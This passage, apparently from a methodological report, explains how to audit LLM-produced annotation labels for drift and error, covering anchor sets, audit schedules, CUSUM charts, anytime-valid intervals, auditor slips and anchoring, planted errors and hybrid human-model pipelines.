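Event audits miss changes that the team doesn't know about. A partial remedy is to have the current model relabel a fixed set of human-labelled items, which Li calls anchors, at regular intervals. This takes no new human work. Because the items and their human labels stay the same, only a change in the model or prompt can systematically shift the gap between the model's labels and the human ones. Camuffo and colleagues recommend a similar set for research projects, with the acceptable amount of change fixed in advance. They advise researchers to store the set with a date and a digital fingerprint that would reveal tampering, and to make any corrections in a new version instead of editing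 the original.

A fixed set of anchors has to be large enough to reveal a change of model. Li simulated the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in streams of 1,200 chatbot answers. With 50 anchors and one re-scored after every 20 answers, the method detected the switch in 7% of runs. With 200 anchors and one re-scored after every five answers, it detected the switch in every run, although in a repeat on text summaries it did so in only 83%.

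A fixed set, however large, contains no new kinds of data, and its labels go out of date when the guideline changes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a content-moderation system that periodically refreshes its expert labels for this reason. The schedules therefore work best together, with a paired comparison before each known change, frequent automatic checks on the fixed set, and a regular random audit of new labels.

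### Small audits often or large ones rarely

A regular audit needs a rule for when to raise the alarm. A common choice is three standard errors above the normal error rate:

alarm limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If the normal error rate is 4% and the team audits 200 items a week, the alarm limit is 8.2%, so it takes 17 errors to exceed it. If the true rate rises to 8%, the team should expect 16 errors a week and has a 43% chance of finding at least 17, so it will take 2.3 weeks on average to notice the change. With 50 items a week, the limit is 12.3%, and it takes seven errors to exceed it. The team has only a 10% chance of finding that many in any one week, so it will take about ten weeks on average to notice.

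A rise in the error rate from 4% to 8% adds 4,000 wrong labels a week during the delay. The larger audit requires 7,800 more human labels a year and prevents about 30,000 wrong labels each time such a rise happens. Whether the larger audit is worthwhile depends on how often these rises happen and how much harm a wrong label does.

The team could instead audit 800 conversations every four weeks, the same amount of work as 200 a week. The alarm limit falls to 6.1%, and if the rate has been 8% for all four weeks, the audit has a 98% chance of raising the alarm. But if the rise comes just after an audit, nobody can notice it for four weeks. If it comes halfway between two audits, the sample mixes two good weeks with two bad ones, and the chance of an alarm is slightly under half.

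Large audits are better at detecting small rises in the error rate, while frequent audits are better at catching sudden failures. If the error rate jumped to 20%, checking even 50 labels a week would usually reveal it in the first week. Waiting four weeks would add 64,000 wrong labels.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, gets more from small audits by adding their results together. For 50 audits a week, the team should expect two errors at a 4% error rate and four at 8%. It takes the midpoint, three, and keeps a running score:

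new score = old score + errors this week − 3, or 0 if the result is negative

The alarm sounds when the score reaches 5. If the team finds 2, 5, 4, 3 and 5 errors in successive weeks, the score goes 0, 2, 3, 3, 5, and the alarm sounds in the fifth week, even though no week reached the limit of seven errors. Resetting negative results to zero prevents a long run of good weeks from hiding a later problem.

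The table compares the plans, assuming that the rise comes just after an audit and that each audit samples from all the labels made since the previous audit.

| Plan | Average wait after a rise to 8% | Average wait after a rise to 6% | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 a week | 2.3 weeks | 10 weeks | 6 years |
| 800 every four weeks | 4.1 weeks | 9 weeks | 30 years |
| 50 a week | 10 weeks | 35 weeks | 5 years |
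| 50 a week with CUSUM | 5 weeks | 15 weeks | 4 years |

With the same 50 audits a week, CUSUM halves the wait but gives slightly more false alarms. It isn't always the best detector. Li tested Page–Hinkley, a method of the same type, on the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash. With its limit set to keep false alarms rare, Page–Hinkley detected the change in only 8% of runs on chatbot answers and 40% on summaries. Li's own method, which uses a form of betting explained below, detected it in 97% and 83%, respectively.

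Netflix's limit for the model varies with the auditors' scores. Kong and colleagues compare the model and each auditor with the majority label, and an alarm sounds if the model scores more than two standard deviations below the average auditor. If three auditors catch 95%, 90% and 85% of the bad explanations, the limit is 80%. If they catch 100%, 90% and 80%, it drops to 70%. This avoids blaming the model for a difficult week, but the rule would also become more lenient if some auditors grew careless. A standard deviation calculated from three people is also very unstable. The alarm never sounded during the five-week test, so the test doesn't show whether it would catch real drift.

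These calculations show how quickly each plan should work in theory. Three searches of the preprint server arXiv for papers since January 2025 found no study that compares audit frequencies in live annotation. The searches covered label changes after model updates, audit frequency and periodic human review, and CUSUM monitoring of LLM judges. They did not include news, medical databases or the wider web.

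### Why a team can't stop at the first good result

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid if the team decides how many items to audit before it starts. Teams are often tempted to check the results as they come in and stop once the interval is below the target. The estimate moves up and down as the audit grows, and a lucky run may push the whole interval below the true error rate. If the team stops then, the error rate it reports will be too low. The more often it checks, the more likely this becomes, and with unlimited checks the interval would be certain to exclude the true rate at some point.

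Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. Li simulated a test that compares recent results with the baseline after every new observation, which he describes as standard industry practice. Each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, but over a whole stream with no drift, the chance of at least one was 75% for chatbot answers and 67% for summaries.

One solution, as in ATLAS, is an interval that is valid at every moment. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) construct one in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*. Their method, AAELI, estimates an average of human labels, such as the prevalence of harmful advice. It makes a separate series of imaginary bets against each possible value of the average, starting each series with a stake of 1. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever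 reaching 20. AAELI rules out every value against which the stake reaches 20, and the remaining values determine the interval. Since the 5% limit covers the whole series of bets, the team can check after every item and stop whenever it likes.

AAELI also decides which items people audit. It uses the audits so far to predict how much human labels vary among items with similar features and model labels, then sets each item's audit probability in proportion to the standard deviation, as in Neyman allocation:

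audit probability = σ / τ, but never below a chosen minimum or above 1

Here σ is the predicted standard deviation of the human label, and τ is chosen to keep the average within the budget. In the running example, a 1% budget would give probabilities of about 3.7% for flagged conversations and 0.8% for unflagged ones, the same 300–700 split as before. The minimum prevents extreme weights.

In a simulation, this rule needed 10% fewer human labels than random auditing to reach a narrow interval. Auditing items the models were uncertain about worked about as well as random auditing, and auditing items they disagreed on worked clearly worse.

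Gao and colleagues also tested AAELI on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human choices between pairs of chatbot answers. They estimated how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the same choice as people, which was about 62% of the time. To get an interval ten percentage points wide, AAELI needed about 870 human labels, while the best rival, RASI, needed about 1,100. They drew repeatedly on stored labels rather than doing new audits.

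Being able to stop at any time requires many more human labels. By the ordinary formula, a simple random sample of about 360 human labels would give an interval of that width without a model, if the team fixed the sample size in advance. AAELI makes sense if the team needs to watch the results and stop early.

It also assumes that all items come from one unchanging source and that human labels contain no errors, so it isn't a drift detector. If the error rate were 4% for the first thousand audits and 8% for the next thousand, the interval would narrow around 6%, which was never the true rate. Li uses the same betting idea to test whether the gap on the anchors still equals its starting value. This gives a drift alarm that the team can check at any time, and it sounded falsely in about 3% of the runs without drift.

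### What to do when an audit fails

The team should first hold the batch so that nobody publishes or trains on the labels while it investigates. If a new prompt or model version probably caused the problem, the team can also return to the previous version. Kong and colleagues keep the previous instructions for this purpose, and a person has to approve any replacement.

The next step is to find the cause, which may lie with the auditors. In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026), a person and the model label each sampled conversation independently. If they disagree, a more senior reviewer sees both labels and the model's reasoning, then decides. When quality falls below the limit, the investigation covers both the people and the model, without assuming which is at fault. Three checks help to distinguish the possible causes.

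| Check | Likely cause if the result has changed |
|---|---|
| Run the current model and prompt on the fixed set | A change in the model or prompt |
| Have current auditors blindly relabel items from an old audit | A change in the auditors or in how they read the guideline |
| Compare error rates on familiar and new subjects | New kinds of data |

A bad audit may have more than one cause. If the model has changed and new data has arrived in the same week, the team has to fix the model before it can tell how much the new data contributes to the errors.

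The team then has to relabel the affected items. If the cause was a prompt change on a known date, these are the items labelled since that date. Otherwise, labels from before the last successful audit may also be wrong, because with 200 audits a week, a week with an 8% error rate passes 57% of the time. The team can audit an extra random sample from each earlier week to find out when the problem started. A repaired model can do the relabelling if its new labels then pass an audit.

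The team also needs to correct results it has already released. Suppose the rise from 4% to 8% consisted entirely of false flags. The model would flag 12% of conversations, and subtracting the old correction of 2.28 points would give a prevalence of 9.7% when the true figure was still 5.72%. The team has to calculate a new correction from audits of the affected weeks. If it has also released the labels, it should publish a new version of the dataset and explain what has changed.

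*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), for example, examines the 1,047 test questions in MedCalc-Bench, a public dataset of medical calculations that researchers were already using to test models. An LLM checked each published answer five times and flagged those it judged suspect in a large majority of runs. The same model then recalculated answers, again in five runs. Because one model did both jobs, a misunderstanding could survive both stages, which is a good reason to involve physicians.

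Finally, the team has to audit the repaired pipeline on a fresh random sample. Testing it on the conversations that failed the first audit would show only that it can now handle those conversations.

### Labels that tune a prompt can't measure its error

It is reasonable to use the mistakes found in a failed audit to improve the prompt, but the same labels can then no longer show how often the new prompt is wrong. Suppose the team writes ten new prompts, each with a true error rate of 6%, and tests them all on the same 200 audited conversations. Each should make about 12 errors, but some will do better by luck. If their mistakes were unrelated, the best of the ten would make only about seven. The team would choose that prompt and report an error rate of 3.5%, but its error rate on new conversations would still be 6%. Copying audited conversations into the prompt as examples makes the problem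 worse, because the model has then seen the answers.

Yuan, Gu and colleagues (2026) divide the human labels into three parts in *CALICO*, a program that helps researchers turn a labelling guideline into prompts. The program uses the first part to find errors and improve the prompt, the second to choose between versions, and the third only once, at the end, to measure the result. It goes back to an earlier version if performance on the second part drops too far. It also checks whether any conversations from the second or third part appear word for word in the prompt, although this wouldn't catch a paraphrase. When a user suggests a change, the program shows how the new prompt differs from the old one and saves the new version only if the user approves.

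Yuan and colleagues tested this on conversations with AI companions, which two trained coders had labelled separately. Tuning raised agreement with the held-out labels by an average of 13 percentage points for one coder and 7.4 for the other. The prompts also reproduced each coder's habits. A prompt tuned on the first coder's labels agreed with her about how intimate a message was on 75% of the held-out messages, but with the second coder on only 41%. The comparison used only 35 messages, but the gap is large. It suggests that if auditors gradually become more lenient and the team keeps tuning the model on their labels, the model may become more lenient too, and the drift won't show up as disagreement.

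Netflix also adds each week's audit labels to its tuning pool. This doesn't distort the weekly figures as long as the company calculates them before any tuning and draws a new sample the following week.

Some people skip the separate test labels and revise the prompt until the output looks right. *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) tested this with twenty people, nearly all graduate students, who wrote prompts for GPT-4o to rate the sentiment of tweets about COVID on a five-point scale. They looked at the model's labels for 10 or 50 tweets, revised the prompt and repeated this at least four times. Each person then labelled 50 other tweets by hand, and the researchers used these labels only to score the prompts.

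After four revisions, accuracy had risen for nine people, fallen for ten and stayed the same for one. The average went from 54.2% to 55.3%. Some of the individual changes must be due to chance, since 50 tweets give only a rough measure of accuracy, but there was clearly no general improvement. People who saw 50 tweets per round did somewhat better: six out of ten improved, compared with three out of ten among those who saw only 10 tweets. The model is now old and the task is very subjective. Still, participants rated the tool's help in improving their prompts at 6.4 out of 7 on average, so their impressions could not replace a fresh set of human labels.

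## How reliable are the human auditors?

The calculations so far treat the auditors' labels as correct, but auditors can go wrong in several ways. They make random slips. They read the same guideline differently, sometimes with good reasons on both sides. In assisted review, they may accept a wrong label because the model suggested it. Some use a model of their own to do the work. A team needs to know which problems it has, because some make the model being audited look worse than it is and others make it look better.

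### How slips inflate the model's error rate

Suppose the model gets 4% of labels wrong, about the rate in the running example, and a blind auditor gets 5% wrong through slips unrelated to the model's errors. With yes-or-no labels, the two disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

measured error rate = 4% × 95% + 96% × 5% = 8.6%

In 1,000 audits, the team would find 86 disagreements and report an error rate of 8.6%, more than twice the model's true rate of 4%. The auditor would be at fault in 48 of those disagreements. If an expert settled all 86, the measured rate would fall to 3.8%. It would miss the other 0.2 points because the model and the auditor would make the same mistake on some conversations and so would not disagree.

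A team that knows the auditor's error rate, e, can also correct the figure by calculation:

model's error rate = (measured rate − e) / (1 − 2e)

This gives 4% if the team uses the correct value of e, 5%. If it assumes 4% instead, the result is 5%, and if it assumes 6%, the result is 3%. The team therefore has to know its auditors' error rate about as precisely as it wants to know the model's.

Slips distort the estimated prevalence of a rare category even more. Only 5.72% of the conversations contain harmful advice, but the auditors would mark 10.1% as harmful, because they would wrongly flag 5% of the many harmless conversations. The difference estimator, PPI and DSL all estimate the average human label, so they would move the model's estimate from 8% to about 10.1%, further from the truth. For a more common category, false alarms and misses can nearly cancel out. In simulations by Chew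 and Williams with a true prevalence of about 43%, prevalence estimates from uncorrected human labels were off by less than one percentage point on average, although the same labels badly distorted a regression.

The table gives invented examples of how different kinds of auditor error would affect the result.

| What the auditors do | Measured error rate of a model that is wrong 4% of the time |
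|---|---|
| Label everything correctly | 4.0% |
| Make unrelated slips on 5% of items | 8.6% |
| Split evenly on a contested 10% of items and label the rest correctly | 8.6% |
| See the model's label and accept 40% of its mistakes | 2.4% |
| Take 30% of their labels from a model that makes the same mistakes | 2.8% |

### Slips or disagreement?

With one human label per item, a team can't tell slips from genuine disagreement, and both produce the same 8.6% in the table. Having two people label the same items helps. If both make unrelated slips on 5% of items, they will disagree on 9.5% of items, scattered across the collection. If auditors are evenly split on a contested tenth of the items, two of them will disagree on 5% of all items, all within that tenth. More labels per item make the difference clearer, since ten auditors who only make slips will rarely split five to five.

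If the chatbot in our blood-pressure conversation had added "but mention it to your doctor at your next visit", the conversation would be contested, with some auditors calling it harmful and others disagreeing. Labelling more conversations would not resolve the disagreement, so the team has to change the guideline or decide whose reading counts. Until it does, the model's error rate on such items will depend on whose labels are treated as correct.

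Some human disagreement seems to come from the items themselves. In a preregistered experiment, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared crowd workers with LLMs on about 280 texts, chosen to include many contested ones. The crowd workers disagreed more with each other on the texts that also divided the LLMs. Random slips wouldn't produce that pattern, but some of these texts may just be hard, with a right answer that both people and models tend to miss. Either way, disagreement between models could give a team an inexpensive way to find items that need several human labels.

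In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, a domain expert relabelled 120 items without seeing the labels from German-speaking crowd workers. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of the items, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd had been unanimous. The expert agreed less with individual workers (average kappa 0.65) than with the majority (0.73). A single crowd label is therefore a weaker standard than a majority, and a split vote is a sign that an item needs an expert.

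### Seeing the model's label first

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see (anchoring) and to rely too much on automated advice (automation bias). In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how model suggestions affect labelling in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID and vaccination, using 20 themes. One group saw no suggestions. The others saw GPT-4's suggestions as a list, as a list described as coming from AI, or as labels already highlighted on the form.

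A majority of people chose only 40% of GPT-4's suggested labels when they couldn't see the suggestions, but 81–87% when they could. Telling them that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. When labels were highlighted, the share that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38%.

This changed what a researcher would conclude from the labels. The blind group applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to four excerpts, while a group that saw suggestions applied it to 19. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the blind labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although its own labels were the same in both comparisons. Suggestions from Llama 3.1 had a similar effect, raising that model's score from 0.44 to 0.79. In an audit, a gain like this would look like better performance by the model.

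People who saw GPT-4's suggestions felt more confident but were no faster. They took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds without suggestions. However, they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were, so the suggestions themselves may not have slowed them down.

The themes were subjective, so the experiment can't show how many of the changed labels were worse. Some people may have noticed a theme only because they saw it in GPT-4's labels. Experts might also defer less than crowdworkers. Three literature searches found no replication from 2026. However, *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a review of annotation practice in education research, cites evidence that wrong model labels can make people less accurate.

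### Which wrong labels people catch

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with right answers. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had actually written the suggestions by hand to control the errors. Each person checked ten tables, of which the last seven counted towards the results. Four of those seven had a wrong suggestion.

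People dealt correctly with about two thirds of the suggestions. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or year, but only 31% of errors that required applying the rules about what counts as a valid figure. If all of a model's errors were of this last kind, assisted reviewers would measure a true error rate of 4% as 1.2%. Deference to the suggestions can't explain all the mistakes, because nearly four in five people rejected a correct suggestion that took specialist knowledge to recognise as correct. No group worked without suggestions, so it is unclear how much the suggestions contributed to the mistakes.

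Half the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also overturned fewer correct figures. The paper's abstract mentions only the harm, but this group was slightly more accurate overall (68% compared with 66%). That difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors. For an audit, the drop in rejections matters more than accuracy because it lowers the measured error rate. A team that wants to measure errors should first ask only whether the label is right, and collect corrections afterwards.

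Offering a bonus of £0.75 to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Participants whose first three suggestions were all wrong were no more careful afterwards than those whose first three were all right. People who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. The researchers measured attitudes for fewer than half of the participants, and they couldn't assign attitudes at random, so scepticism may not be the cause.

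### The case for assisted review

Assisted review can be much faster. In *AnnoABSA* (2026), people identified what a text gives an opinion about and whether the opinion is favourable. In a small experiment with eight pairs of measurements, model suggestions cut the average time per example by about 30%, from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds. The clinical research coordinators described earlier saved at least 40% of their time when a model filled in their spreadsheet. Suggestions probably save more time when people would otherwise have to find and type out the answer than when most of the work is reading and deciding.

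*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) compared assisted and blind checking. Two people checked a model's labels for 24 emotions and other qualities on 40 Polish texts, then did the task again without seeing the model's labels. Blind checking took about 50% longer, and agreement fell slightly, so the researchers chose assisted checking for another 160 texts.

Two people are too few to support a general estimate. Both may have been unusually quick or slow at one of the tasks, and with only two pairs of times, a standard significance test would require the average difference to exceed 12.7 times its standard error. The blind round also came second, so practice or fatigue could have affected it. The small drop in agreement doesn't rule out anchoring, because people can agree just as often on different labels. Langner and colleagues report that the model agreed with each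 person slightly more than the two people agreed with each other, but they had adopted assisted review for most of the texts, so this can't show how well the model matches independent judgement.

A model can also detect things that people miss. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators had labelled over 10,000 short texts for what they reveal about the speaker, such as gender or diet. People later relabelled a subset chosen for disagreements. Judged by the new labels, the original ones had precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine categories, but recall was often around 0.5. For example, the model had detected that an Italian speaker who complains that a dish doesn't look vegetarian is probably vegetarian, which the annotators had missed. Recall was probably higher in the whole collection, because the subset concentrates on problem cases.

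The same project offers a good compromise, in which people give their own label before seeing the model's. A team can use the first label to measure the model's error rate and the second to correct the dataset. This takes longer than ordinary assisted review, but the measurement stays independent.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Psychologists have found that people searching for targets, such as weapons in luggage X-rays, miss a larger share of them when they are rare. This is called the low-prevalence effect. One explanation is that searchers who seldom find anything learn to stop looking sooner. Another is that they come to demand stronger evidence before reporting a target.

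Auditors can reasonably demand stronger evidence when harmful conversations are rare. Suppose a chatbot's answer contains a vague phrase that is 20 times as common in harmful advice as in harmless advice. If half of all conversations are harmful, one with this phrase has a 95% chance of being harmful. If only 1% are harmful, as among the unflagged conversations in the running example, the chance is 17%. An auditor who wants to be right as often as possible would label the conversation harmful in the first case and harmless in the second. This would keep overall accuracy high but miss harmful advice, so paying auditors for accuracy could encourage them to miss more of it.

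These misses make the model look better than it is. If auditors overlook 30% of the harmful conversations that the model also missed, they will find the equivalent of 644 of the 920, and the model's estimated recall will rise from 84% to 88%.

It isn't clear how strong the effect is when people check labels. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, more than half of the suggestions that counted were wrong, so the measured catch rates may be too optimistic for a model that is wrong 4% of the time. A sensible precaution is to mix the groups of a stratified audit and hide which group each item comes from. If auditors read 300 flagged and 700 unflagged conversations in random order, about 19% of them are harmful, compared with 1% if they read the unflagged group alone.

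### What blind audits, planted errors and second opinions can do

A blind audit removes deference to the model's label, but it doesn't prevent slips or settle contested cases. These need adjudication, and the adjudicator can be biased too. In *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), a person and an LLM each label everything, and a judge settles their disagreements, seeing the two labels in random order without knowing which came from the LLM. Because the labels conflict, the judge has no single suggestion to accept, an advantage that Yi also claims for the directory transcriptions. As in that project, some items where the labels agree still need checking.

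To measure how many errors the auditors catch, the team can mix planted errors, which are wrong labels on items with known answers, into the audit without telling them. If auditors find errors in 2.4% of the model's labels and catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the model's true error rate is about 2.4% / 0.6, or 4%, assuming they don't reject correct labels. With 100 planted errors, uncertainty about the catch rate alone means the true rate could be anywhere from 3.4% to 4.8%.

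Planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. A team that planted swapped digits in the greenhouse-gas task would measure a catch rate of 82% and learn nothing about the errors that people caught only 31% of the time. Easy test questions have a similar weakness. Schroeder and colleagues included questions on which nearly everyone had agreed in a trial. People failed 11.6% of them, and seeing suggestions did not significantly change that rate, even though the suggestions strongly affected the rest of their work. Passing such a test shows that auditors understand the task, but not that they are judging independently.

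Having several auditors label each item works well when their mistakes are unrelated. If three auditors each mislabel 5% of items independently, their majority is wrong on only 0.7%, and the measured error rate of the model falls from 8.6% to 4.7%. But using three auditors triples the work, and it doesn't help when they all make the same mistake. In simulations by Chew and Williams, using two human labels instead of one didn't remove the bias in a regression, because people tended to make mistakes on the same hard items.

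Literature searches found no experiments that test rotating auditors or planting errors in audits of model labels. Rotation could stop one person's habits from affecting a whole subject or period, and it lets the team compare auditors on similar items, but new auditors need time to learn the guideline. Feedback should be based on adjudicated labels, because auditors who are told only when they differ from the model may learn to agree with it.

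### Auditors who use AI

A blind audit also fails if the auditor asks another model for the answer. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (404 Media, 22 September), Cox (2026) reported that several contractors on projects to improve OpenAI's models had been fired for doing this. Some of these projects involve more than ten thousand contractors. The report draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors, two of whom said that people had been dismissed for using AI. One admitted using AI and provided what they said was a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

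Cox says these people were fired by the companies that employ contractors on OpenAI's behalf, though later accounts may say OpenAI dismissed them. Two of those he interviewed had worked for one of these companies, Mercor, which told him its contracts ban LLMs and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. He doesn't say how many people were fired in total. Some of the contractors doing this kind of work rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers, which differs from auditing a model's labels, but an auditor working at home through a long list of conversations has the same opportunity to use AI.

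The report doesn't show how common the practice is, because it covers only people who got caught. One internal document forbids reviewers from using AI-detection software, which it calls unreliable. Reviewers look instead for signs such as repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work. Most of these signs appear only in written comments, so reviewers can't look for them when an auditor just clicks "harmful" or "not harmful".

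Secret use of AI would also distort the usual checks on auditors. Two people who use the same model will agree more often, so their labels will look more reliable. Comparing auditors with an LLM could make this worse. *Auto-Features* (2026), a project on car adverts, used an LLM to screen 44 annotator accounts. It removed two whose agreement with the LLM was very low and replaced their 30 records with the LLM's labels. A manual review confirmed that these two had misread the task, and overall agreement between people and the LLM rose only slightly, from a kappa of 0.687 to 0.693. But a team that applied this test strictly would drop people who disagree with the LLM for good reasons and keep anyone who copies from it.

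A label from a person's account may therefore not be independent. Where independence matters most, a team can have some items labelled under supervision, on computers without access to AI tools, and compare these labels with those that auditors give the same items elsewhere.

### Correcting the auditors with a few expert decisions

A team that can afford experts for only part of the audit can use the experts' decisions to correct the other auditors' labels. Chew and Williams's extension of DSL, mentioned earlier, is designed to do this. They call it partially adjudicated design-based supervised learning (PA-DSL).

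PA-DSL uses three nested samples. In the running example, the model labels all 100,000 conversations, two ordinary auditors each label the same random 1,000, and experts settle about 250 of those. The team can give conversations on which the auditors disagree a higher chance of going to an expert. But every audited conversation must have some chance, even if the auditors agree on it, because otherwise nobody would discover the mistakes they share.

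The first correction turns the auditors' labels into an estimate of the expert's label. The team trains a small statistical model, μ, to predict the expert's label from the two auditors' labels, the original model's label and anything else it knows about the conversation. For each audited conversation it then calculates:

audit value = μ + (v / ρ) × (a − μ)

Here v is 1 if an expert labelled the conversation and 0 otherwise, ρ is the chance that an expert would label it, and a is the expert's label. Suppose the auditors disagree, μ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.5. If no expert labels the conversation, its audit value is 0.5. If an expert labels it, the value is 1.5 for harmful advice and −0.5 for harmless advice. When half of such conversations are harmful, these values average 0.5, which matches the true rate.

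The second correction is ordinary DSL, with the audit value in place of the human label. It uses the 1,000 audit values to correct figures computed from all 100,000 model labels.

The alternative is to run DSL on the 250 expert labels alone, which also gives an unbiased estimate but ignores the information in the ordinary auditors' labels. In simulations with 50,000 items, PA-DSL's typical error was 17% lower than that of DSL on expert labels alone when the auditors were good, and 10% lower in a more realistic case. On about 116,000 Wikipedia comments with real crowd labels, the reduction was about 15%, although the "expert" labels there came from a separate panel of crowdworkers. When the model was weak, the auditors were unreliable and experts checked only a tenth of the audit, the reduction was about 1%.

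PA-DSL doesn't require the auditors to be unbiased or independent of each other. Even if they just copied the model's labels, the result would still be valid in large samples, though their work would add almost nothing. Chew and Williams suggest auditing 10–20% of a collection and sending 10–25% of the audited items to experts. These percentages come from their simulated collections, where even the low end means 5,000 audits and 500 expert decisions, so a smaller project shouldn't assume they apply.

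The method requires the expert labels to be correct. Chew and Williams tested this by making 5% of the expert labels wrong, with more errors at high values of the variable they were studying. The estimated effect of that variable was about 13% too small, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time. Using the expert labels alone gave almost the same result.

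## Do hybrid pipelines do better than people or models alone?

Hybrid pipelines usually need fewer human labels than people working alone, and they often make fewer mistakes than the model alone. It is much less clear whether they give better labels than people for the same money, because few studies make that comparison. A fair test would have people alone, the model alone and the hybrid label the same items for the same total cost, then score each against reference labels that came from none of them.

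The cost of a hybrid pipeline has to include all the work involved, such as setting it up, writing prompts, labelling calibration items, settling disputes and auditing the results. Leaving some of this out can change the outcome of the comparison. HyPAC's published saving of 78.5%, for example, falls to about 37% once the calibration labels are counted. People working without a model should also be free to spend their budget well, for example on second opinions.

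In the running example, suppose people relabel the 10,000 conversations on which the model is least confident, without seeing the model's labels. The 1,620 errors among the other 90,000 remain, and people add some mistakes of their own. The table shows how the result depends on people's error rate.

| How often people are wrong | Error rate, people alone | Error rate, model alone | Error rate, hybrid |
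|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of all conversations, doubtful or not | 1.00% | 4.12% | 1.72% |
| 5% of all conversations, doubtful or not | 5.00% | 4.12% | 2.12% |
| 5% overall, but 25% of the doubtful ones | 5.00% | 4.12% | 4.12% |

In the first row, the hybrid is less accurate than people but uses a tenth as many human labels. In the second, it is more accurate than either people or the model alone. In the third, the conversations that confuse the model also confuse people, so the 10,000 human labels don't improve accuracy. Comparing the hybrid only with the model can't distinguish the first case from the second.

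### When the reviewers also supply the reference labels

Some studies treat the labels from assisted review as correct, then use them to score the pipeline that produced them. Suppose reviewers see the model's label for all 100,000 conversations, catch 60% of its errors and never change a correct label. Scoring everything against their labels would give these results.

| | True error rate | Error rate if the reviewers' labels count as correct |
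|---|---|---|
| People working blind, with slips on 5% of items | 5.0% | 6.5% |
| Model alone | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| Model with reviewers | 1.6% | 0% |

The hybrid now has no errors by definition. The model also looks better than it is, as in any assisted audit. People who worked without the model look worse than they are, because their correct labels count as errors wherever the reviewers accepted a wrong label from the model.

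Agreement between reviewers can't replace a reference label, because people who see the same suggestion may agree on the same mistake. This makes one of the largest measured time savings hard to interpret. In *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection*, Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues (2025) asked three annotators to sort 355 propaganda tweets about Russia's war in Ukraine by technique, such as slogans or appeals to fear. In a second round, annotators also saw phrases that Llama 3.3 70B had picked out of each tweet and the technique it had assigned to each phrase. The average time per tweet fell by 73%, from 152 to 41 seconds. All three annotators chose the same technique for 48% of the tweets, up from 8% in the first round.

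The researchers measured these times, but the suggestions may not explain the whole difference. The second round used different tweets, the most experienced annotator had left and a newcomer had joined, and the other two had already practised the task. The researchers had also set aside 94 tweets in which the model found no propaganda, although 30 of them contained fairly clear examples. Suggestions saved no time in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, where separate groups labelled the same texts with and without them.

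The study had no independent reference labels for the techniques, so it can't show whether accuracy improved. The researchers hid the model's label for the whole tweet to keep the annotators' judgement independent, but the phrase labels often indicated what it was. In tweets with at least three extracted phrases, the first phrase's label matched the hidden label 77% of the time. The annotators' majority choice agreed closely with the hidden labels (kappa 0.84), which could mean that the model was accurate or that the annotators deferred to it. For the tenth of tweets without a majority, the researchers used a random LLM prediction as the human label.

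### A test against unassisted transcriptions

Yi's work on French medical directories comes closer to a fair comparison, because two people transcribed the test page without help from a model and reconciled their versions. The page, from 1887, has about 380 fields, such as doctors' names, addresses and consulting hours. Yi ran two pairs of models on it. For each pair, a reviewer settled the fields where the models differed. A final reviewer then settled the fields where the two reviewed versions differed. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the reference.

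| Method | Word error rate | Fields people dealt with |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model (Qwen3-VL) | 4.4% | 0 |
| Worst single model (Grok 4) | 14.1% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL, with a reviewer | 3.0% | 70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4, with a reviewer | 0.8% | 100 |
| Both pairs, with a final reviewer | 0.3% | 186 |

The hybrid did clearly better on this page than any model alone. The two remaining errors came from ambiguous print. In one, a hyphen at a line break looked like a faded letter, and Claude and Qwen both read the name Taibout as Taitbout. The other pair of models gave different spellings, but the reviewer also chose Taitbout, so the final comparison showed no conflict. With only two errors, the true rate for similar pages could easily be two or three times as high.

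People also introduced errors. The reviewer for Claude and Qwen accidentally left every field of one entry blank, which helps explain why that pair did worse despite having the better models. Measured by characters instead of words, the error rate of that reviewed version was 1.8%, compared with 1.4% for Qwen alone. The final review caught most of these errors.

The study doesn't show whether the hybrid does better than people alone. The two unassisted transcriptions could have provided that comparison, but Yi doesn't report how far either differed from the reconciled version or how long each took. The project's researcher was both a reviewer and the final reviewer, and the acknowledgements thank one other person for doing the annotations. The same two people may therefore have made the reference transcription. If so, their knowledge of the page could have helped the hybrid.

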